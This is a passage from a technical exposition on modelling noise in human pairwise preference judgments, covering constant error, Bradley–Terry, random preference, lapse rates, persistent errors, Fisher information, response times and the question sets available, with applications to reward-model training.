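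Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden also found in 1998 that constant error was usually inadequate. But the simplest value-dependent model fit their results poorly too. A 50% chance of $10.10 *dominates* a 50% chance of $10, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The difference in value is tiny, so a Fechner model predicts that people will pick the worse gamble almost half the time. In experiments, people choose dominated gambles much less often than the model predicts.

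### Preferences that vary from one question to the next

The *random preference* model explains why a small difference in value can still be easy to judge. In this model, a person's preference vector varies around an average, and each answer follows whichever vector the person has at that moment. Suppose our reader's weights on detail and brevity average 1 each and vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares the chance of picking the summary that is worse by the average weights:

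| Pair of summaries (detail, brevity) | Gap in value | Constant error | Bradley–Terry | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) or (4, 6) | 2 | 15% | 12% | 19% |
| (5.4, 5.0) or (5.0, 5.2) | 0.2 | 15% | 45% | 19% |
| (5.1, 5.1) or (5.0, 5.0) | 0.2 | 15% | 45% | 0.2% |

The middle pair offers the same trade as the top one at a tenth of the size. Under random preference, the gap in value and its fluctuations both shrink tenfold, so the error rate doesn't change. In the bottom pair, one summary is better on both features. The reader picks the worse summary only when a weight varies enough to turn negative, making more detail or more brevity undesirable. If both weights are always positive, the reader never picks the worse summary.

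*A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared random preference, Fechner noise and constant error on data from two samples of 46 people. The best fit combined random preference with a small constant chance of error, which economists call a *tremble*. Random preference accounts for most of the variation, and trembles account for the occasional choice that no plausible preference would produce. Trembles became less frequent as subjects gained experience, so a learner that assumes a fixed error rate may misjudge even the noise that doesn't depend on preferences.

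Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models and treated each as a hypothesis that data can reject. He concluded that, for predicting choices, the choice of noise model may matter much more than the choice between expected utility and its rivals.

Where the noise enters can also affect how much a learner gains from choosing questions carefully. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences followed a linear model. When the noise entered after a person had valued both alternatives, a Bayesian learner did better by choosing informative questions than by asking random ones, even at high noise levels. When the model's weights varied instead, choosing informative questions had almost no advantage at nearly every noise level they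 tried.

### Kidney patients and language-model responses

Most of the economic evidence concerns small amounts of money. Moral choices show a similar pattern, although the evidence is less precise. Keswani and colleagues describe an experiment by Boerstler and colleagues (2024) in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient might have three elderly dependents and five years on the waiting list, while the other worked longer hours but had no dependents and had waited only a year. Participants completed ten sessions on separate days, each with 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session.

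For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often a person departed from their own most common answer. On some pairs, this happened 10–18% of the time, far less than if participants had been guessing. For a pair shown ten times, someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their most common answer about 38% of the time. The figure is below 50% because chance alone usually gives one answer a majority.

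People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, as we would expect if errors depend on value. But a choice may feel difficult for reasons other than closeness in value, such as high stakes or patients who differ in ways that are hard to compare. Many participants also gave the features noticeably different weights from one session to the next, so some of the changed answers may reflect changes of mind rather than mistakes.

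People who compare language-model responses face some similar problems. Developers use these comparisons to train reward models, which score another model's outputs. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers widely use the Bradley–Terry model for this, so reward models typically start from the assumption that the error rate varies from pair to pair.

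One way to check this assumption is to ask annotators how much better their preferred response is, and see whether they agree more often on pairs with a strong stated preference. Suppose two annotators share the same preferences. If each errs 15% of the time regardless of the gap in quality, they agree on 75% of pairs at every gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they agree on about half of pairs when the gap is 0.2, 79% when it is 2 and 96% when it is 4.

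Greater agreement on strong preferences would fit the Bradley–Terry model, but it wouldn't rule out a constant error rate. Annotators may also differ in what they like, and these differences are most likely to divide them when neither response is clearly better. Suppose 60% of annotators truly prefer one response, 40% prefer the other, and everyone errs 15% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree only 51% of the time, compared with 75% if everyone preferred the same response and erred at the same rate.

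The stated strength can also mislead, because the same person gives it at the same time as the choice. Someone who has misread a response may be very confident about the wrong answer. A better test would show the same pair to the same annotator twice, some time apart, and sort the pairs by how strongly other annotators felt about them. Differences in taste between annotators wouldn't make any one annotator switch answers, so more switching on the pairs that others found close would be much better evidence against a constant error rate.

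### Combining lapses with value-dependent noise

A learner can allow for both kinds of error by adding a *lapse rate* to the Bradley–Terry model. With probability λ, the reader ignores the summaries and picks one at random. Otherwise, the reader follows the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)).

If λ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If values differ so much that the reader never errs except during a lapse, it becomes constant error at a rate of λ/2. The table gives the error rates when the reader lapses on 10% of questions:

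| Gap in value | Constant error | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 45% | 46% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| 4 | 15% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 15% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Lapses cause nearly all the mistakes on easy questions but make little difference on near ties, where the reader is almost guessing anyway. They also limit the information gain from a balanced cut. Without lapses, the gain approaches one bit as the gaps in value grow. If the reader lapses on 10% of questions, it can't exceed 0.71 bits, because the error rate never falls below 5%.

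To estimate the two parts separately, the learner needs both easy and difficult questions. Suppose every pair has a gap of 2 and the reader errs 16% of the time. The reader may lapse on 10% of questions, or may never lapse but have weights about a sixth smaller. Both explanations fit the answers equally well at this gap. But in 100 easier questions, with a gap of 8, the reader who lapses would make about five mistakes, while the reader with smaller weights would probably make none.

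An attention check should therefore compare a good summary with a terrible one, perhaps a summary of a different article. Two nearly identical summaries would make a poor check, even if one is slightly better on every feature, because a reader who picks the worse one may have lapsed or may not have noticed the difference.

A reader who lapses may also press the left-hand button out of habit instead of choosing at random. If this happens 10% of the time, the reader picks A ten percentage points more often when it is on the left, however much the two summaries differ in value. Showing some pairs in both orders reveals the habit, and randomising the order stops it from consistently favouring one kind of summary.

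Allowing for a small lapse rate also makes the learner less sensitive to accidental clicks. In the earlier example, a wrong answer on a pair with a gap of 8 changed the odds by a factor of nearly 3,000. With 10% lapses, the factor is about 19. The model still assumes that lapses are independent. If a reader gets bored and clicks through the last ten questions, the lapses occur together, and the learner should discount the whole run.

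### Errors that persist when a question is repeated

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, that shows how the persistent errors Jamieson and Nowak describe could arise. The prompt was a question about who was president of South Africa. One response named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second. Someone who hadn't heard about the change of president might have chosen the first, and would probably have chosen it again the next day. A majority vote wouldn't help if most annotators shared that outdated belief.

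To see how much persistence matters, suppose a reader has a settled answer to each question, and 10% of these settled answers are wrong. On any given occasion, the reader also has a 6.25% chance of slipping and giving the opposite answer. The total error rate for a single question is 15%, as in the earlier examples, but repetition has much less effect:

| Times asked | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 10% of settled answers are wrong |
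|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 10.0% |

Repeating a question averages out random slips but doesn't correct mistakes that a person makes every time. If the two possible true answers are equally likely beforehand, even unlimited repetitions yield at most 0.53 bits about the true answer, compared with one bit if the errors were independent.

Persistent errors also cause experiments on switching to understate the error rate. The reader in this example changes their answer 12% of the time when asked twice. A researcher who assumed independent errors would infer an error rate of about 6%, although the actual rate is 15%. Switching rates therefore measure only how often people depart from their settled answers, and may understate even that if people remember what they said and try to be consistent. Waiting several days between questions reduces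 the effect of memory, but it also gives people more time to change their preferences.

Some of what looks like persistent human error is a fault in the learner's model. Keswani and colleagues suggest that someone choosing between kidney patients might give more weight to dependents when the patient is young. A linear model with fixed weights can't represent this preference, so it will mispredict some of the person's choices. The person will make the same choices when asked again, because those choices reflect what they prefer. If the learner allows for the possibility that its model is missing something, repeating the questions only increases its confidence that this is so. Otherwise, repetition increases its confidence in the wrong weights.

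Asking about a different pair that tests the same preference can be more useful than repeating a pair. In the linear model, summaries scored (8, 3) and (6, 5) produce the same cut as summaries scored (7, 4) and (5, 6). If the reader misunderstood a sentence in one of the first two summaries, the second pair avoids that mistake. The second pair won't help if the reader dislikes the dry tone of detailed summaries and the learner hasn't recorded tone as a feature, because the new summaries will probably be dry too.

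## When errors grow as the alternatives get closer in value

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on how strong the preference is, so errors carry information that they wouldn't if the rate were constant. But fine distinctions take far more questions, because the pairs that test them are near ties.

### Direction and strength

The preference vector still determines the true answer, so the chain rule of information theory splits the information gain into two parts:

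I(preferences; answer) = I(true answer; answer) + I(preferences; answer | true answer).

The part involving only the true answer measures what the learner finds out about which summary the reader prefers. The other part measures what the answer would add if the learner already knew that. This second part is zero under preference-independent noise, but under Bradley–Terry noise it is positive whenever the learner is unsure how strong the preference is.

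Suppose the learner considers four possibilities equally likely: A is better by 4 points, A is better by 0.2, B is better by 0.2, or B is better by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reader errs 1.8% of the time at a gap of 4 and 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2, for an average of 23.4%. If the error rate were 23.4% at every gap, an answer would provide 0.215 bits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer provides 0.439 bits, because it also gives 0.224 bits about the strength of the preference.

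If the reader says "A", the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 77% under either noise model. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer also changes the learner's estimate of the gap's size. If A is better, the chance that the gap is large rises from 50% to 64%. If B is better, the chance that the gap is large falls from 50% to under 4%, since a reader with a strong preference for B would rarely say "A".

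When errors grow as the alternatives get closer in value, noisy answers can be more useful than perfect ones. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) considers pairs in which one option is better on every feature. A reader who values both detail and brevity and never errs will choose a summary scored (8, 6) on those features over one scored (7, 5), so the answer gives no information about the weights. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a reader with weights of 1 each errs 12% of the time on this pair, and a reader with weights of 0.5 each errs 27% of the time. The error rate therefore determines d + b, where d is the weight on detail and b is the weight on brevity. The error rate on a second pair, scored (8, 6) and (6, 5), determines 2d + b, and the two rates together determine both weights.

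Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove that no learner can reliably recover the weights from noiseless answers to such pairs. They contrast this with a result by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a learner can recover the weights under Bradley–Terry noise if the pairs differ in enough directions. But the contrast depends heavily on the noise model. These pairs resemble dominated gambles, on which people err less than models like Bradley–Terry predict, so a learner should trust the Bradley–Terry error rates least on these pairs.

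### The gain from a near tie

As the learner becomes more certain, its questions get harder for the person answering. A balanced cut passes through the middle of the remaining preference vectors, so once those vectors are close together, they are all close to the cut and the question is a near tie. This does no harm under constant error, but under Bradley–Terry noise it makes the answer almost random.

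To see how much information is left, suppose the learner knows the reader's weight on brevity and has a normal posterior for the weight on detail, with standard deviation s. It picks a pair that would be exactly tied if its best guess were right. Let a be the *slope*, the amount by which the gap in value changes when the weight on detail changes by 1. In the linear model, the slope is the difference between the two detail scores.

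The Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight near a tie, so the reader picks A with probability of about ½ + gap/4. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ½ + x is about 1 − 2x²/ln 2 when x is small. The learner considers both answers equally likely, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit, and the gain is the average of 2(gap/4)²/ln 2. The average squared gap is (as)², which gives

gain ≈ (as)² / (8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18 × (as)² bits.

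Both the straight line and the entropy formula are approximations for small gaps. The table compares the result with a numerical calculation for a normal posterior:

| Slope × standard deviation | Approximate gain (bits) | Calculated gain (bits) | Gain with 15% constant error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not valid | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 3 | not valid | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.135 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.39 |
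| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.39 |

When the learner is very uncertain, an answer teaches it more under Bradley–Terry noise than under a constant 15% error rate, because most of the gaps in value it considers possible are large. An answer teaches more under the constant error rate when the slope times the standard deviation of the learner's belief about the gap falls below about 2.3. Canal and colleagues prove a related result for the ideal point model, a lower bound on the information gained from a balanced question. The bound rises with the reader's reliability and with the spread of the posterior at right angles to the cut, and it approaches one bit as either becomes very large.

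### Nine questions or four hundred

These small gains add up slowly. The entropy of a normal distribution is log₂ s plus a constant, so a question that lowers the entropy by 0.18(as)² bits shrinks the standard deviation s by a fraction (as)²/8. Equivalently, each near-tie question adds a²/4 to the *precision*, 1/s².

Under Bradley–Terry noise with a slope of 1, each question adds ¼ to the precision. Cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises the precision from 1 to 100, which takes 99 × 4 = 396 questions. Under 15% constant error, each question removes 0.39 bits of entropy, so the same reduction, which is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, takes about 9 questions. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes another 9 questions under constant error and another 39,600 under Bradley–Terry noise.

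The calculation for Bradley–Terry noise assumes that the posterior stays normal, that every question is an exact tie and that each answer has its average effect. Early questions reduce the error less than the calculation predicts, as the table shows. But no method of choosing questions with a slope of at most 1 can do better than the calculation on average. If the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the van Trees inequality, a standard limit on the accuracy of Bayesian estimates, implies that the mean squared error after n answers is at least 1/(1 + n/4). Reducing the mean squared error to 0.01 therefore takes at least 396 answers.

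Nine questions is also a minimum, because it assumes that the learner always finds a perfectly balanced cut and that the posterior ends up normal. In practice, early mistakes leave some probability far from the truth, which raises the standard deviation more than the entropy. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak (2008) guarantee that noisy binary search on the interval from 0 to 1 has an average error of at most √2 e^(−nc²/2) after n questions, where c is the distance between the error rate and 50%. For 15% errors, c is 0.35 and this bound falls tenfold every 38 questions. Even at this slower guaranteed rate, constant error is much easier to deal with than Bradley–Terry noise.

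Pairs with a larger slope would reduce the difference. Doubling the slope cuts 396 questions to 99, if the available summaries include suitable pairs.

### From exponential to polynomial learning

When the chance of a wrong answer is constant, the learner's uncertainty shrinks by a constant factor with each question, so its estimation error falls exponentially with the number of questions, n. Under Bradley–Terry noise with a limited slope, the estimation error falls like 1/√n. Castro and Nowak show that the difference comes from how the chance of a wrong answer changes close to the boundary, where the two alternatives are almost equal in value.

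A learner chooses a point x on a line, sees a noisy yes-or-no label, and wants to find the threshold θ where the more likely label changes. For a reader with an ideal summary length, x is the midpoint between the lengths of the two summaries and θ is the ideal length. Near the threshold, the probability of a "yes" differs from ½ by an amount proportional to |x − θ|^(κ−1). When κ = 1, the probability jumps across ½, as under constant error. When κ = 2, it crosses ½ in a straight line, as under the Bradley–Terry model.

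They measure success by the *excess risk*, the learner's extra chance of mispredicting a label compared with someone who knows the threshold. When κ = 1, the excess risk can fall exponentially. When κ is larger than 1, no strategy can guarantee a rate faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)). For κ = 2, this rate is 1/n, and the corresponding error in locating the threshold is of order 1/√n. The excess risk grows with the square of that error because a learner who is slightly wrong about the threshold mispredicts only points whose labels are almost random anyway. *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) derives the same lower bound more simply, using a technique for analysing optimisation algorithms.

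Castro and Nowak also describe a method that nearly reaches this rate by running the noisy binary search of Burnashev and Zigangirov on a grid of points. If the grid points are a distance t apart, the nearest useful question is roughly t from the threshold, where the probability of a "yes" differs from ½ by an amount proportional to t. Telling such a probability from ½ takes a number of answers proportional to 1/t², so halving the grid spacing roughly quadruples the number of questions. The threshold might lie exactly on a grid point, where answers carry no information, so Castro and Nowak run three searches on slightly shifted grids and accept a location on which two of them agree.

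They consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice because the learner may measure the features imprecisely. Some summaries that appear to be just on one side of the boundary are then really on the other, which blurs the jump into a slope. A learner who scores detail and brevity with a language model would probably face the same problem, so the nine-question figure may be optimistic even when the reader's own mistakes are unrelated to the gap in value.

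Choosing questions well still helps, but how much depends on what the learner assumes. In Castro and Nowak's setting with κ = 2, the excess risk falls like n^(−2/3) for randomly placed questions and like 1/n for well-chosen ones. Their learner isn't given the shape of the probability curve, so only answers near the threshold help to locate it. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry formula can also use answers from further away, so its threshold error falls like 1/√n even with randomly chosen questions. For that learner, better questions reduce the number needed by some factor but don't change the rate.

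#### Several features

With several features and no noise, each extra digit of accuracy also takes a fixed number of questions per feature. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik assume that the m weights are positive and sum to one, and that the learner can construct any pair. Without noise, the learner runs a binary search along each of m − 1 dimensions and locates the weights to within a distance ε after a number of questions proportional to m log(√m/ε).

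With noise, their algorithm repeats each question and takes a majority vote. If the vote is decisive, the learner discards the losing side of the cut. If the vote remains close to half and half, it concludes that the preference vector must be close to the cut and stops searching in that direction. Their bound on the number of questions is proportional to

log(1/δ) / (p₀ − ½)²,

where δ is the chance of failure and p₀ is the probability of a correct answer at a gap of ε/√(m − 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, p₀ − ½ is about ε/(4√(m − 1)), so the bound grows like 16(m − 1)/ε². With two features, 1/(p₀ − ½)² is about 1,600 for ε = 0.1 and 160,000 for ε = 0.01. The proof also multiplies the number of repetitions by the number of different questions, roughly m log(√m/ε), but the final bound omits this factor.

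Like any majority vote, this one doesn't correct persistent errors. The slow rate doesn't come from repetition, though, because the lower bounds also apply to learners who never repeat a question.

Canal and colleagues give an upper bound for the ideal point model that shows both regimes at once. To shrink a measure of the posterior variance to ε, a learner who asks balanced questions in the most uncertain direction needs a number of questions of order

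d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (εk²),

where d is the number of features and k is the smallest slope it uses. The d log(1/ε) part is the noiseless rate, and the rest is the cost of noisy near ties. Their lower bound for all strategies contains only the noiseless part, which they suspect is a weakness of their proof. The van Trees inequality supports this suspicion: if the slope can't exceed a fixed limit, every strategy needs a number of questions that grows at least like 1/ε.

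### Questions that are too easy

A learner also gains little by replacing near ties with pairs that have an obvious winner, because the reader's answer is then almost certain whatever the exact weights are.

*Fisher information* measures both effects. It describes how sharply the probability of an answer responds to a small change in an unknown quantity. If the reader picks A with probability p, it is the squared rate of change of p divided by p(1 − p). In the Bradley–Terry model, p changes at a rate of a·p(1 − p), so the Fisher information is

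a² p(1 − p).

At a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, which gives the a²/4 in the earlier calculation. At a gap of 5, the reader picks the better summary 99.3% of the time and p(1 − p) is 0.0066, about 38 times smaller. With the same slope, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 would take nearly 15,000 questions at this gap, compared with about 400 near a tie.

For a learner with little uncertainty left, the information gain is about 0.72 × a² p(1 − p) s² bits. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that many methods that select training data by Fisher information or gradient size approximate information gain in this way. The approximation doesn't work for constant error. The probability of picking A is then flat on each side of the cut, so the Fisher information there is zero. At the cut, the probability jumps, which allows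 exponential learning but leaves the Fisher information without a finite value.

With several features, Fisher information becomes a matrix. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write it for the linear Bradley–Terry model as the sum over all questions of

(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ p(1 − p),

where x and y are the feature vectors of the two alternatives. The difference x − y determines which combination of weights the question tests, and p(1 − p) determines how much the answer helps. A comparison of two summaries with the same brevity provides no information about the weight on brevity, however close the choice is. Shen and colleagues compare a question with an obvious answer to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which would tell us little about how good either player is. They recommend pairs with varied features and moderate differences in value. This matters for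 language models, where the scores of two responses can be far apart.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

So far the goal has been to find where a reader is indifferent. Near ties are poor questions for measuring how strong the reader's preferences are. At an exact tie, doubling both weights leaves the difference in value between the summaries at zero, so the reader still picks each one half the time.

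Suppose the learner knows the ratio of the two weights and wants to find their overall size. If the weights are 1% larger, every gap is 1% larger too. The slope with respect to a proportional change in strength is therefore the gap itself, and the Fisher information is

gap² × p(1 − p).

This is zero at a tie and shrinks again when the gap is very large. It peaks where gap × tanh(gap/2) = 2, at a gap of about 2.4, where the reader picks the better summary 92% of the time. The table shows the Fisher information at each gap as a share of its highest possible value, assuming the same slope throughout when the goal is to locate the point of indifference:

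| Gap in value | Reader picks the better summary | Information about the point of indifference | Information about strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.7% | 38% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.1% | 5% |

At the most informative gap, each answer provides about 0.44 units of Fisher information about the logarithm of the strength. A learner would need about 230 answers to estimate the strength with a standard error of 10%, or about 36 for 25%. From a handful of comparisons, a learner can therefore find out which of two features matters more to a reader but can learn little about how much the reader cares.

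Under constant error, the learner finds out only the direction of the preference vector, which is still enough to rank the summaries.

A learner who wrongly assumes Bradley–Terry noise will still produce an estimate. If the reader errs 15% of the time on every pair, the learner will infer a gap of about 1.7 from any of them. The learner can detect the mistake by asking about a pair whose features differ twice as much in the same direction. If the assumption is right, the gap should double to about 3.5 and the error rate should fall to 3%. If the error rate stays at 15%, the estimate of strength is meaningless.

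Even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, the learner can measure the strength of a reader's preferences only relative to the noise in their judgments. A reader who cares twice as much about everything gives the same answers, on average, as one whose judgments fluctuate half as much. So we can't tell from choices alone whether a consistent reader has stronger feelings than an inconsistent one or is just more careful.

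### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response time also indicates how strong a preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) combines choices and response times using the *EZ diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for and against each option until the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a (here a is the barrier's height, not the slope), then chooses the corresponding option. The evidence drifts at a rate u, the difference in utility between the options. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, so they take longer but make fewer mistakes.

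The model gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au)),
average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au).

The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2au. At an exact tie, the average decision time is a². If a reader takes 4 seconds on average to decide a tie, the model predicts 1.6 seconds at a gap of 5 and 0.8 seconds at a gap of 10. The reader would probably make no mistakes in 50 answers at either gap, so a learner who saw only the choices couldn't tell the two gaps apart, even though the decision times differ by a factor of two.

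Response times can also help to separate strength of preference from caution. Suppose one reader has half the utility difference u of another but twice the barrier a. Their gaps are equal, so both make the same number of mistakes, but the cautious reader takes four times as long. Choices alone reveal only the product au. If the learner scores each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average score divided by the average decision time is u/a. Multiplying au by u/a gives u², so in principle the learner can estimate u and a separately. This works only because the model fixes the amount of noise in the evidence, so the estimates would be wrong for a reader whose evidence is noisier than the model assumes.

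To estimate preferences from many pairs, Li and colleagues calculate the ratio u/a for each pair and fit a linear model to these ratios. This recovers the weights up to a constant factor, which is enough to find the best option. When the reader answers a single pair many times, recording decision times as well as choices provides about 1.8 times as much Fisher information as choices alone at a gap of 2, and about 15 times as much at a gap of 5. At a tie, it provides almost no extra information. Decision times therefore help with easy questions, where choices are least informative, but they don't fix the slow rate of learning near indifference.

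Li and colleagues also point out that near ties take longer to answer, which matters when the reader's time is limited. With choices alone, a near tie provides 38 times as much information per question as a gap of 5, but only about 15 times as much per second of decision time. Counting the time spent reading the options would bring the two figures closer together.

They tested the method on finding a person's favourite option within a fixed time. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. The learner that used response times consistently made fewer mistakes than learners that used only choices. It did almost as well when it didn't know how much of each response time the person had spent taking in the question. Because the answers were simulated, the results show how useful response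 times are if people behave as the model assumes, but not how far real people depart from it.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to nonlinear reward models and to datasets in which the learner doesn't choose the questions. They show that when a linear model is estimated from choices alone, the error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, but adding response times makes the growth polynomial. This is because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, while the average decision time shrinks only in inverse proportion to the gap.

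Using a pair's estimated average response time directly to convert choices into rewards would let any error in the estimate distort the reward. To reduce this distortion, Sawarni and colleagues start with a rough reward model, which they can fit to choices alone, and use it to correct for the difference between each observed time and its estimated average. Small errors in the rough model and the estimated times then largely cancel out. Their method outperformed learning from choices alone in experiments with synthetic data and image preferences.

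Response times are harder to interpret when people compare texts. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in a pair of images as constant, but that for language it may depend on the text. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds for a 300-word summary, so it would be easy to miss that a strong preference made the decision one second faster. Li and colleagues add that crowdsourced participants vary in how closely they pay attention. A reader who skips both summaries and clicks at once would look like someone with a very strong preference, unless the learner also accounts for the inconsistency of their choices.

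## Which questions the set of alternatives makes possible

A learner can gain the full channel capacity from every question only if it can always find a pair that best divides the remaining possibilities. This is usually possible when summaries can be written to order, but in an existing collection, most pairs may be uninformative, or none may divide those possibilities evenly.

### Alternatives made to order

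In the linear model with preference-independent noise, how much a comparison can teach depends only on the direction of the difference between the two alternatives. Under Bradley–Terry noise, it also depends on the size of the difference.

Pallone and colleagues show that the learner can get every direction if the set of alternatives has a non-empty *interior*, meaning that it contains some alternative and everything within a small distance of it. Suppose the learner can write a summary with any scores between 4 and 6 on both features. Starting from (5, 5), it can move up to one point in any direction, so it can always write a second summary that makes the cut it needs.

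A set of alternatives with an interior allows questions in every direction, but so do some sets without one. A circle has no interior, because a small step inwards or outwards leaves the set, yet its chords run in every direction. The same is true of a sphere in any number of dimensions. If all feature vectors have length one, a learner can therefore ask questions in every direction, provided that it can use any point on the sphere.

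If every direction is available, a balanced cut always exists. Suppose some pair puts 70% of the probability on the first alternative's side. Turning the difference between the two alternatives through 180 degrees swaps them, so the first side ends up with 30%. Because the prior is continuous, the probability changes continuously as the cut turns, so it must pass through 50%. The same argument works with 128 features, since the learner can turn the difference within any plane that contains it. It also works after every answer, because Bayes' rule turns one continuous distribution into another.

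With constant error, a learner who can make alternatives to order can therefore reach the channel capacity on every question, whatever its prior.

### When every cut is balanced

If the noise treats the two alternatives differently, the best cut may be uneven, and an uneven cut isn't always available. Pallone and colleagues describe this limit using *halfspace depth*, which John Tukey introduced in 1975. The halfspace depth of the origin, δ, is the smallest probability on one side of any hyperplane through the origin. The other side of that hyperplane has probability 1 − δ, and rotating the hyperplane between these extremes produces every share in between. The learner can therefore give an alternative only a share of the probability from δ to 1 − δ, and any share in that range is possible.

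If a learner knows only that the reader likes both detail and brevity, the depth is zero, so every share is available. The depth is zero because the possible preference vectors fill a quarter of the plane, and some lines through the origin miss that quarter entirely.

The other extreme is a normal prior with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. Each preference vector is as likely as its opposite, so every hyperplane through the origin has half of the probability on each side, and the depth is ½. If a split of two thirds to one third were best under the noise model, no pair of alternatives could produce it.

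The learner loses very little from this. Pallone and colleagues offer the two-thirds share as a hypothetical and don't describe any noise that requires it. For the one-sided errors discussed earlier, the best cut is never more uneven than about 63/37. Even if some noise did require two thirds, a balanced cut would lose at most a quarter of the capacity. This is because the information gain is a concave function of the share and is zero when the share is zero, and ½ is three quarters of the way from zero to ⅔.

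The problem also tends to disappear after one answer. For the reader who picks the left-hand summary 30% of the time when the right-hand one is better, the best cut gives the right-hand summary 42% of the probability. With the zero-mean normal prior, the first question has to be 50/50, so it teaches 0.010 bits less than the best cut would. If the reader then picks the left-hand summary, the probability that it is better rises to 77%, the depth falls to 23%, and the learner can use the 42/58 cut. If the reader picks the right-hand summary, the depth falls to zero.

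The ideal point model avoids the difficulty because its cuts don't have to pass through the origin. With a normal prior, the learner can place the cut 0.43 standard deviations from the mean, so that two-thirds of the prior probability lies on one side.

### More than two alternatives

For questions with three or more alternatives, the learner needs a share for each alternative. Pallone and colleagues prove that a suitable question exists if the largest required share is below 1 − δ, and that none exists if it is above. The largest share can't be above 1 − δ because readers who like one alternative best also prefer it to any one of the others. That puts them all on one side of a single cut, and no side of a cut has more than 1 − δ of the probability.

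The proof of the first half starts with two features. It divides the circle of possible directions into arcs with the required probabilities, each shorter than half the circle, and then builds the alternatives one at a time. Each alternative is a small step from the last, at right angles to the boundary between their two arcs. If the learner knows only that the reader likes both features, and the learner wants three summaries that the reader is equally likely to choose, the boundaries fall at 30 and 60 degrees. Summaries scored (6, 4.27), (5, 6) and (3.27, 7) produce those boundaries. With more than two features, the learner picks a suitable plane and uses the same construction inside it.

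When errors are equally likely to fall on any of the wrong alternatives, the best question gives each of the m alternatives a share of 1/m. This share is less than ½ when m is three or more, and 1 − δ is always at least ½, so the learner can always ask this question.

For other kinds of noise, Pallone and colleagues limit the total loss. Let σ be the amount by which the largest required share exceeds 1 − δ at a given question, or zero if it doesn't. Over K questions, the expected information falls short of K times the capacity by at most

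R × (1 + 1/(m − 1)) × (the expected sum of σ² over the K questions).

R is the constant in the upper half of the sensitivity bound: the loss is at most R times the squared distance from the best cut. The printed theorem uses r, the smaller constant from the lower half, but the proof uses the upper half and so needs R. With r, the theorem would imply that the largest and smallest possible losses on the first question are equal under a zero-mean normal prior. The printed theorem also assumes that every feature vector is available, but the proof only needs the set of available vectors to have a non-empty interior.

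Pallone and colleagues conclude that the learner's entropy falls at a linear rate, meaning that the information gained grows in proportion to the number of questions. Their bound doesn't quite establish this, because the loss it allows could exceed the capacity. Their conclusion still holds, because an even split among m alternatives is always available and, by concavity, yields at least 1/m of the capacity. A learner with two alternatives can therefore always get at least half the capacity.

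### Fixed lists

Most learners choose what to compare from a list. A hundred summaries form 4,950 pairs, and the corresponding cuts divide the possible preference vectors into a finite number of cells. All the readers in a cell rank the hundred summaries in the same order. Under constant error, no comparison from the list can distinguish these readers, so the linear rate can't continue indefinitely. In the linear model with two features, 4,950 lines through the origin create at most 9,900 cells, so the learner can get no more than 13.3 bits about a reader from the list, however many questions it asks.

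This matters if the learner will use the estimated weights to judge summaries that aren't on the list, but not if it only has to recommend one from the list, since everyone in a cell has the same favourite.

Some long lists let the learner find out very little about the reader. Suppose that a summary loses one point of brevity for each point of detail it gains, so its two scores always add up to 10. The summaries then differ only along one line, and every comparison tests only whether the reader puts more weight on detail or on brevity. If the reader never errs, the first answer settles this and the other 4,949 pairs add nothing. If the reader errs 15% of the time, further answers make the learner more certain, but all the answers together can't provide more than one bit. Recording more features doesn't help if a single setting, such as a target length, changes all of them in proportion.

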